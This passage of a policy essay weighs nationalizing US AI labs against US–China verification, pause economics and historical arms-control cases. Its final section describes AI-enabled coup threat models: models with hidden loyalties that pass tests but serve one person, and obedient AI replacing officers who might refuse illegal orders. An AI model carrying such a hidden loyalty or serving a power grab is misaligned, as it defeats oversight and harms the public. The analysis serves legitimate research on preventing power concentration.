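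A government could put a civilian agency in charge of a national project and keep military work off the site. But it might well do the opposite, since security is the main reason governments give for taking control. A project that shares buildings, staff and chips with the armed forces is about the hardest kind to inspect. A rival would also have little reason to assume that a defence ministry buying 100,000 chips had a harmless purpose, whereas a company might only want to sell more subscriptions.

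### Would private ownership reassure a rival?

The argument so far assumes that rivals regard private developers as private, but some evidence suggests that they do not. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. Xiao (2025), quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*, found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. They treated the private company's abilities as "an extension of state capabilities", although it was based in London and was working on a board game.

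This evidence concerns military researchers, whose job is to look for threats, and it doesn't establish what Chinese leaders believed. But the same connection would be easier to make today. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Cairo Review essay adds that a former NSA director joined OpenAI's board, and that leading American developers have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. A reader in Beijing who already believes that Washington and the labs work together can mistake such comparisons for official policy.

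Jensen Huang of Nvidia has objected to the nuclear comparison because his company's chips also run video games and medical scanners. He has an interest in selling those chips, but the essay takes his warning seriously. If developers keep describing AI as a weapon, both governments will have more reason to treat it as one.

According to the essay, Beijing will probably see the Fable 5 episode the same way, as further proof that American labs belong to a national-security system, rather than mainly as a safety dispute. American analysts often assume that Chinese developers belong to such a system too.

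Private ownership may therefore offer a rival little reassurance. This weakens Barnett and Scher's argument that private development looks like business as usual, since Chinese observers may have stopped believing that some time ago. It also means that nationalizing the labs would reduce trust less than critics suppose, though it would still reduce it somewhat. A Chinese official who thinks the labs are independent can now point to Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, but could no longer make that argument under a national project.

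### Can a government promise not to use its advantage?

A government that fully controls its AI programme can promise to limit it, but rivals have to believe the promise. The main obstacle to a credible American promise not to destroy rival states is what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the "power shift" problem. The promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger, when the penalties that restrain it now may look trivial.

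Some familiar signals of peaceful intent are therefore unconvincing. Suppose an aggressive government expects to gain 100 from dominating its rivals. It would willingly spend 20 now to look harmless, because this would help it avoid an attack until it was ready. A peaceful government might also spend 20, so a rival could not tell the two apart. A promise to stay peaceful is convincing only if the government would lose more than 100 by breaking it.

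One proposal is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Even according to the paper that proposes this, an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and no American government is likely to agree to the idea soon. A more ordinary proposal is to make the president consult Congress before any first strike.

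Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure what AI can do. Suppose a Chinese leader sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give any country dominance over the others, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy China. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If the leader would start a war to avoid any risk above 10 per cent, American measures that cut the last figure to 20 per cent would prevent that war, because the combined risk would fall to 5 per cent. If the leader were already certain about the first two points, the same measures would leave a risk of 20 per cent, which is still above the threshold.

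State control lets a government make a promise on behalf of the whole programme, but it also removes people who might have resisted breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. An independent company might resist an order to delete that passage, while a government department would presumably obey. The company's resistance might not achieve much, since the Pentagon found another supplier within a day of Anthropic refusing its terms.

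### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspection could replace some of this trust, but it seldom does, even though arms races are expensive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to what inspectors learn. A state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors look everywhere, but they would also learn things that would help in a war. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

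As an example with invented numbers, suppose China promises not to train models above some limit and the United States inspects. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to China, cheating successfully is worth 25, and getting caught is worth nothing. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, cheating is worth 25(1 − *p*) on average. This falls to 10 when *p* reaches 60 per cent, so inspectors need at least that chance of catching cheating to deter it. The agreement is also worth 10 to the United States. If the secrets its inspectors picked up were worth more than 10, the United States would do better to break the agreement and exploit them, so China would refuse to let the inspectors in.

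| Type of inspection | Chance of catching cheating | Value of secrets learned at a company's site | Value of secrets learned at a military site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Meters on power and chips | 50% | 1 | 3 |
| Scheduled visits | 70% | 3 | 12 |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 95% | 8 | 30 |

Either kind of visit would work at a company's site, but no method works at a military site, because visits reveal too much and the other methods detect too little. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect inspections in general to be riskier where the armed forces own and run the sites than where civilian firms do. Iraq was an extreme case. The office responsible for hiding its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the weapons would have learned how to reach him. Iraq obstructed them even after it had suspended the programmes, and the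 United States took this as a sign of guilt.

This is a strong argument against putting frontier AI inside the security services, but the two superpowers did agree to inspections of state-run missile factories. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", until American officials realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides accepted that some cheating could go undetected. In the table, a meter that detected 65 per cent of cheating and revealed secrets worth only 4 would serve the same purpose at a military AI site.

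The arms treaties between the world wars suggest that national AI projects might be easier to limit by agreement than a commercial industry. The great powers limited battleships because these took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft because factories making airliners could switch to bombers. A huge national AI project might be as hard to hide as a battleship, while commercial data centres, like airliner factories, could be converted to military use. But a national project would make agreement only slightly easier if the commercial industry continued alongside it, because those data centres could still be converted.

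Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that both sides would accept a good deal of exposure to avoid it. If the agreement in the example were worth 20 to each side instead of 10, satellites alone would deter cheating, and scheduled visits to a military site would become acceptable too. But governments would have to see the danger that way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a low priority, though it expected this might change.

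### Why a verified pause gets harder to keep

Unlike a halt in building nuclear warheads, a pause in AI development could itself make secret work easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute. It would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

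In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement and 1.0 from an open race, while a country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't respond in time. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. With a probability *p* of timely discovery, cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32 per cent. Inspectors need to catch only about one cheater in three, but they must do so before the cheater catches up. The less time the cheater needs to catch up, the more intensive and expensive the monitoring has to be. If the cheater needs less than 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

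That happens 18.9 months into the pause. The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
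| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |

Gan does not compare state with private control, but the table suggests how they might differ. A government that ran its own programme might be able to restart it at once, whereas one that had to negotiate with several companies might need two months. The faster restart alone would make the agreement last eight months longer. But if military secrecy doubled the resources needed for monitoring, there would be no agreement. Gan counts only those resources and not the secrets that monitoring exposes, and so understates the difficulty at a military site. A Chinese national project that closed the gap in compute would also make a pause harder to agree on.

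The national values and monitoring costs are illustrative, and the exact months are not reliable. The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive in itself, even though in the simulation a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts.

Gan gets a more troubling result using the model's own estimate of the danger, an 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At that risk, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is worth keeping only from then until month 10.4. By this reckoning, the five-year verified pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would need much cheaper monitoring, or some other way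 of making the agreement more valuable over time.

### What company leaders have proposed

While governments argued over access to models, companies made the most specific proposals for limits. After several chief executives backed a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wants the whole industry to use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A lower score means better prediction.

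OpenAI calculates the score on its own unpublished code, using the model before the later stages of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, no developer would pass a first limit until its methods for monitoring AI behaviour reached a definite milestone.

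On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, broadened the proposal. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to have safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

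Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company four days later. He published Anthropic's figures but pointed out that each developer tests its models on different private code, so nobody can compare the scores. The measure also misses what a model learns in later stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. A limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, and Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous.

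Kaplan's objections are hard to answer as long as companies measure themselves. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluating its top models in September at a real cost to its business. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs, much as Fudenberg and Koh had recommended.

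Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they argued that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows.

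A government could remove this difficulty by setting the limit itself, without owning any developer, because companies that obey a regulation are not colluding.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US and Chinese governments have powers that the companies lack, but so far their agreements have been less detailed. According to the Cairo Review essay, a dialogue on frontier AI was already under discussion, mainly because of Mythos, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Axios reported that, after another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

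The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be. China, in its account, referred to keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

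An unwritten understanding may still be useful if both leaders meant it. But the officials who have to carry it out do not know what counts as taking part in a decision. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, by contrast, even specified which factory gate inspectors could watch.

The Cairo Review essay, written before the autumn meetings, had predicted little more. It argued that the dialogue could help with crises but would not limit the race itself, and it warned that each side might just repeat its principles. Washington insists that cooperation must not hand over technology, and Beijing insists that safety must not become an excuse for containment. The incident channel is a start on the short list of practical subjects the essay recommends, which includes incident reports, tests for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, and notice before the release of models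 with serious hacking or biological risks.

In a more ambitious agreement, Trump might promise Xi that American developers would pause, but no statute clearly allows the president to make them do it. The controls his administration has used so far are either voluntary or legally disputed, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt the promise. Congress could address that doubt by giving a regulator the power to order a pause. The developers could stay in private hands, and inspectors would then visit company data centres, which Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests are easier to open to inspection than military ones.

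## What do earlier state-controlled technologies show?

Past government control of dangerous technologies offers some evidence on whether state control makes rivals easier to understand and agreements easier to reach, and three cases are especially relevant. The United States placed nuclear technology under a state monopoly in 1946. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after promising to have none. In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them, which companies and academics were by then developing. State control did not by itself produce understanding or agreement in any of these cases, and the limits that worked best applied to objects that outsiders could count.

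### The American nuclear monopoly

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what it was for, but Soviet spies inside the project kept Moscow well informed.

Congress turned the wartime monopoly into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed. The commission became the only owner of plants that could make enough material for a bomb, and of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. The Act also cancelled patents that were useful only for making such material or weapons.

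Congress also took control of knowledge. All information about designing atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was "restricted data" unless the commission decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The commission could not even exchange information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. As a result, Britain lost access to this information, although it had helped to build the bomb.

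The commission could hire private companies to run its plants, but the government made all the main decisions. The Act also said that any treaty the Senate approved would override it. The United States therefore had about as much control over the technology as a government could want, and a legal way to bargain with it.

### Two governments in control, and no agreement

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department endorsed a plan for an international authority that would own dangerous nuclear plants and materials everywhere. The plan relied more on this ownership than on inspections. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented it to the United Nations in June and added that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would give up its own bombs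 only after the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to check compliance. Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet Union's work while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

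Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would compromise on the Baruch Plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American officials thought they needed the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. The UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

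Soviet archives suggest there was little chance of a deal. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946, a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

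This case counts against the argument that state control makes agreements easier. The American and Soviet governments could each have ordered their own programme to stop, and each leader knew who was in charge on the other side. They failed to agree because neither would accept being the weaker party while the plan took effect. State control also did not make the Soviet programme easy to assess from outside. American officials knew that it existed, but the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came years earlier than their intelligence agencies had expected.

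### What the arms treaties depended on

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech. Both governments had owned their weapons throughout, so ownership cannot explain the timing. But the balance of power had changed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes early American policy as an effort to lock in a lead. Much of that lead disappeared from the early 1960s. Both sides then kept adding weapons that made deterrence less stable, which eventually gave them a reason to negotiate.

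The other change was the satellite. Missile silos and submarines are large enough to count from space, which is how each side checked the other's under the 1972 agreements, presumably with some help from spies. Later treaties required each side to report the number, type and location of the weapons each treaty covered, and inspectors visited to check. Because the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

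Methods for verifying nuclear arms control have worked well. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the strongest systems have had no known major failures and have detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The treaties have been less durable. New START, the last one limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Civil nuclear power helps separate the effect of state ownership from the effect of being able to count reactors and fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 anticipated a change of this kind, since it required the Atomic Energy Commission to report to the president whenever an industrial use became practical. Congress began to loosen the US government's monopoly in 1954, when it let companies own and run reactors under licence. In 1964 it let them own the fuel too, but the government kept the weapons.

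Private ownership of nuclear reactors did not prevent international inspection. In countries such as Japan, inspectors measure the nuclear material at privately owned reactors, check the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. The worst inspection failures occurred at sites that governments had kept secret. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, because these concentrated on the sites that a country declared. Inspectors have since gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites.

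State ownership probably contributed to the missile treaties. Armies owned the missiles and nobody sold them to the public, so a government could agree to scrap them without ruining an industry or fighting a company in court. But the ability to count missiles and nuclear material seems to have mattered more. States had owned the missiles for a quarter of a century before the treaties, and inspectors managed to check civil nuclear material without state ownership.

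### The Soviet biological programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. This is one of the best examples in favour of state control, because a single decision stopped a whole field of weapons work. Over the next three years the US government destroyed its stocks of the weapons in front of American and foreign reporters. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to expand its own programme.

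In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes much of that decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The Soviet Union was far behind the West in genetic engineering, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but several scientists who worked in the programme said he had little personal interest in weapons and used them to gain influence and funding. If they are right, researchers who depend on a government that puts defence first may have reason to turn civilian science into weapons research.

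In 1971 a secret Soviet order set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Another five belonged openly to the military.

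Outsiders knew very little about this programme. Zilinskas explains that it was even more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Even within the General Staff, which directed it, few people knew that it existed. After the Cold War, researchers published two volumes based on interviews with senior Soviet planners about military strategy, and neither "biology" nor "biological" appears in them. Chas (2022) recounts that the full extent of the programme emerged only after two defections. A single chain of command therefore does not necessarily make a state's activities clearer to others.

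The Soviet side also misread the United States. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB security service told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, and the story in Moscow was that the US government had moved the work to universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false but may not have shared the evidence. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals and arms makers win funding.

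Another source of error was a 1970 article in an American army journal about weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet readers were likely to take it as American policy. Zilinskas has to infer some of this because the Soviet records remain secret. Chinese readers could misread American executives' comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons in much the same way. Soviet officials also saw American companies as places where the United States could hide weapons work, which is further evidence that private ownership does little to reassure rivals.

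President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme after the Soviet Union collapsed, and admitted in 1992 that it had broken the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to claiming that it had been purely defensive, and the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

State control was only one cause of this failure. The convention had no inspectors, and biological weapons need only laboratories and fermenters that look much like a drug factory's. Inspections would also have faced Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. But a company would have struggled to hide 50 sites for so long. The Soviet government could classify the work, vet the staff, give them a civilian cover story and punish anyone who talked.

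### Encryption and the Clipper chip

For decades after the Second World War, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. That changed in the 1970s, when IBM developed a cipher that became a federal standard and academics invented the methods that now protect online payments. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that the NSA wanted powers over encryption research like those the government claimed over atomic data. The agency hoped a committee would recommend legal restraints, but the committee suggested only that researchers could voluntarily show the NSA their papers.

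The US government limited encryption inside the United States through export controls, without asking Congress for a law. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence for each foreign customer, which could take months. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so it often sold the weaker export version at home too. The government's export directive of June 2026 similarly took Anthropic's models away from American users.

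The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of its key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the government agreed to let companies export some products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could break in about a month. A 56-bit key, then the federal standard, would take about 65,000 (2<sup>16</sup>) times as long.

In April 1993 the government offered to let companies freely export products with strong encryption if they used a government-designed chip, known as Clipper. Federal agencies would keep copies of the keys and release them to the police under a court order. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes the offer as a carrot and arms licensing as the stick. Few customers wanted Clipper. In 1996 officials tried again, allowing exports of 56-bit encryption for two years if companies promised to build systems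 from which keys could be recovered. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on such systems, but it is unclear how many intended to deliver them.

The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit products. In September 1999 it gave up most limits on key length, and it issued new rules in January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes growing pressure from industry, privacy groups and Congress before this retreat.

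For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups about why the US plan to hold copies of encryption keys had failed. Most thought the main reason was industry's fear of losing foreign markets. In 1993, a trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In 1997, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the plan, and the European Commission rejected it. These decisions ended hope of a common system that would let American companies sell the same product everywhere.

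One interviewee, Richard George of the NSA, disagreed and thought the main reason was federal court rulings that had begun to treat computer code as constitutionally protected speech. But Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's committee on encryption, recalled that briefings for senior officials never presented those cases as important. The interviews are limited evidence, since only a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached took part, and some may have wanted to defend their own record. Diffie and Landau's broader explanation of why the export controls ended gives more weight to the internet and open-source software. Controls designed for a manufacturer's finished product worked poorly on programs written by loose groups of people around the world.

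In the case of encryption, other governments understood American intentions fairly well, and that made agreement harder. In 1998 Washington persuaded 33 countries to control exports of mass-market encryption stronger than 64 bits, though each country could apply the rule as it saw fit. Then Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted communications, and many suspected it was used for commercial spying. They wanted strong encryption to protect themselves from the United States. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end export controls among its members and close partners, and Washington followed a month later.

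The government kept some control. Companies still had to submit products for review, and stricter rules applied to foreign governments and communications networks. The NSA also worked secretly to break commercial encryption and insert weaknesses into it, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in this work because it had lost the public argument. If so, the failure of open control led to hidden control, which other countries would find much harder to assess.

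Diffie and Landau judge that American controls on cryptography succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The controls failed once ordinary businesses needed the technology and could get it elsewhere. American controls on AI face a similar problem, because customers who lose access to an American model can download a Chinese one.

### How far do the cases apply to AI?

| Technology | Owner | Could outsiders count it? | What happened |
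|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Governments | Yes | Inspectors and satellites caught the known serious violations |
| Civil nuclear material | Governments and companies | Yes, at declared sites | Checks worked there but missed secret government sites |
| Biological weapons | Governments | No | The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades |
| Encryption software | Companies and individuals | No | The United States largely gave up its controls |

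The results follow the third column much more closely than the second. This suggests a government seeking an AI agreement should focus less on owning the developers than on finding something inspectors can count. But AI differs from all these technologies, most of all from nuclear weapons.

Governments paid for the bomb, so there was almost no private nuclear industry for Congress to take over when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI, and a similar law would take some of the world's most valuable businesses from their owners. Those owners would have far more money to resist it than the encryption companies had in the 1990s.

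The American and Soviet governments could limit missiles without taking away anything the public used. More than a billion people use AI, so a limit on it might delay products that people and companies want. The history of encryption suggests that such demand can gradually weaken a control even when the security agencies support it.

Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch a government cut up a missile, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

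The chips that train the largest models are physical, so the nuclear comparison fits them better. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that checking these chips could be no harder than the checks states have already accepted, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would have to find secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Governments could start with a limited system and expand it, as nuclear inspectors did when they moved from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. But they would have to work faster, because nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI could change enough to make a treaty out of date before negotiators finished it.

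There are also very few cases to learn from. The nuclear and biological cases involve the same two Cold War rivals, and the encryption case mainly concerns one government's dispute with its own companies and allies. Other examples, such as Intelsat, the international body that ran communications satellites, might support different conclusions. No government in these cases took over a large, profitable private industry during a race with a rival, which is what nationalizing the American AI companies would mean.

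## Does state control concentrate power more than company control?

Nationalizing the American AI companies would give one government command of both the armed forces and the most capable AI, and citizens would have fewer ways to stop it from misusing them. Company control has a similar problem, since a few unelected executives already make decisions that affect everyone. A single national project still looks more dangerous than several competing companies, because a government can restrain companies but there may be nobody in the country strong enough to restrain a government that ignores its own rules. The difference shrinks if one company comes to dominate the industry, or if the companies and the president start to act together.

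### How one project would gather power

Rival developers have the skill to recognise wrongdoing in one another's models and a commercial reason to expose it. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson point out that merging the Western developers would remove this scrutiny. A merger would also put all their resources under one management, and customers who disliked its models could not switch to a competitor's.

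Suppose someone has built a hidden bias into a model, and each of five developers has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 83 per cent. A single project that was equally good at checking its own work would have a 30 per cent chance, and whoever found the bias would have to report it to the organisation responsible. Rivals help less with models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't examine them.

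Competition also spreads the technology. A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so the public gets better AI sooner and more cheaply. A national project would not have this incentive. If it kept its strongest systems to itself, newspapers, opposition parties, courts and ordinary firms would have to deal with it using weaker tools. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking more of future systems that could greatly increase what people can do than of today's chatbots.

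The remaining mechanism is closer integration with the executive. A president could follow one project closely, but not six companies. A single project would therefore work more closely with the White House, gain access to other government resources and have less independence from the people it was supposed to serve.

How much a merger would concentrate power depends on how concentrated it would become without one. Training costs are rising, which favours fewer developers, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that cost alone would leave only one. If training a generation of models cost $50 billion and the market for them was worth $120 billion, two developers could split the market and each make $10 billion. There would be room for only one if the market shrank below $100 billion. Competition law also discourages monopolies. The greater threat to competition is that one developer uses AI to speed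 up its research so much that nobody can catch up. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could make this very unlikely with outside oversight and a requirement that the leader sell others access to models nearly as good as its best.

### How a small group could seize power

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to fire and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could let a small group manage with far fewer people.

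The most direct way to concentrate power is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to one leader. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officers to carry it out, and each is 90 per cent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to 59 per cent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so once one refuses, the others may be less likely to obey than the example assumes.

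A head of government could use this method more easily than a company's chief executive, because unconditional obedience matters most in the army, the police and the civil service. The government could introduce AI systems there for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the designers had made the systems obey the law or the head of government.

Someone could also hide a loyalty inside a model, so that it behaved normally in tests and everyday work but served a particular person when it mattered. The people who train the models are best placed to do this, and at present they work for companies. A few of them could sell a compromised system to an unsuspecting army. If AI systems helped to design their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on. But a merger would probably make a hidden loyalty harder to find, as Hadshar and Davidson note,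 because fewer independent experts could look for it.

A group could also get powerful AI before anyone else and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design while its opponents had nothing comparable. A company could do this while it kept a model to itself, but a rival a few months behind would limit how long the advantage lasted. A national project would have no domestic rival and no commercial need to sell its best systems, and it could legally require everyone who knew about them to keep them secret.

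Less advanced AI can already help a government escape limits on its power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that strengthen authoritarian rule under different types of government. Merged databases, heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight make these systems useful for this purpose, and such features do not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. The systems also do not have to be especially accurate. A recurring problem is that safeguards exist mainly for show, so a national project would need more than safeguards on paper.

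### When would power become permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not necessarily permanent, and that anyone who predicts lock-in after a coup must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the heirs quarrelled, the guards changed sides, the economy collapsed or a foreign army arrived.

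AI could weaken most of these. AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler is gone, and protesters could not win over a police force made of machines. Citizens would also lose much of their economic leverage, since a strike achieves little if AI does the work. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay published by Forethought, lists AGI-enforced institutions among developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects.

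Even a modest gain in a regime's security would add up over time. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the regime would have a 78 per cent chance of lasting that long.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The technology crosses borders easily, and rivals can use it against the regime. A dictator cannot frighten or punish an AI system that stops obeying, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in any human sense. Automation would also leave many citizens out of work and angry with their rulers.

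These would be problems for a dictator, but they would not necessarily help anyone else. An AI system that stops obeying a dictator may not obey the public either. Angry citizens also have less power when they have no jobs, at least if the machines protecting the regime still work. The argument is more convincing for the next few years, while AI systems remain unreliable and regimes need people to correct the systems' mistakes.

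A state seems more likely than a company to make its power permanent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first AGI project improves so quickly that it effectively becomes the world's government. A company is the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with much more force, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over. A government's own project has no higher authority above it, though other countries might still check it by threatening war or by withholding components needed to make chips. Weaker checks at home leave the world more dependent on threats of this kind, which make relations between rival states unstable.

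### What companies decide for everyone

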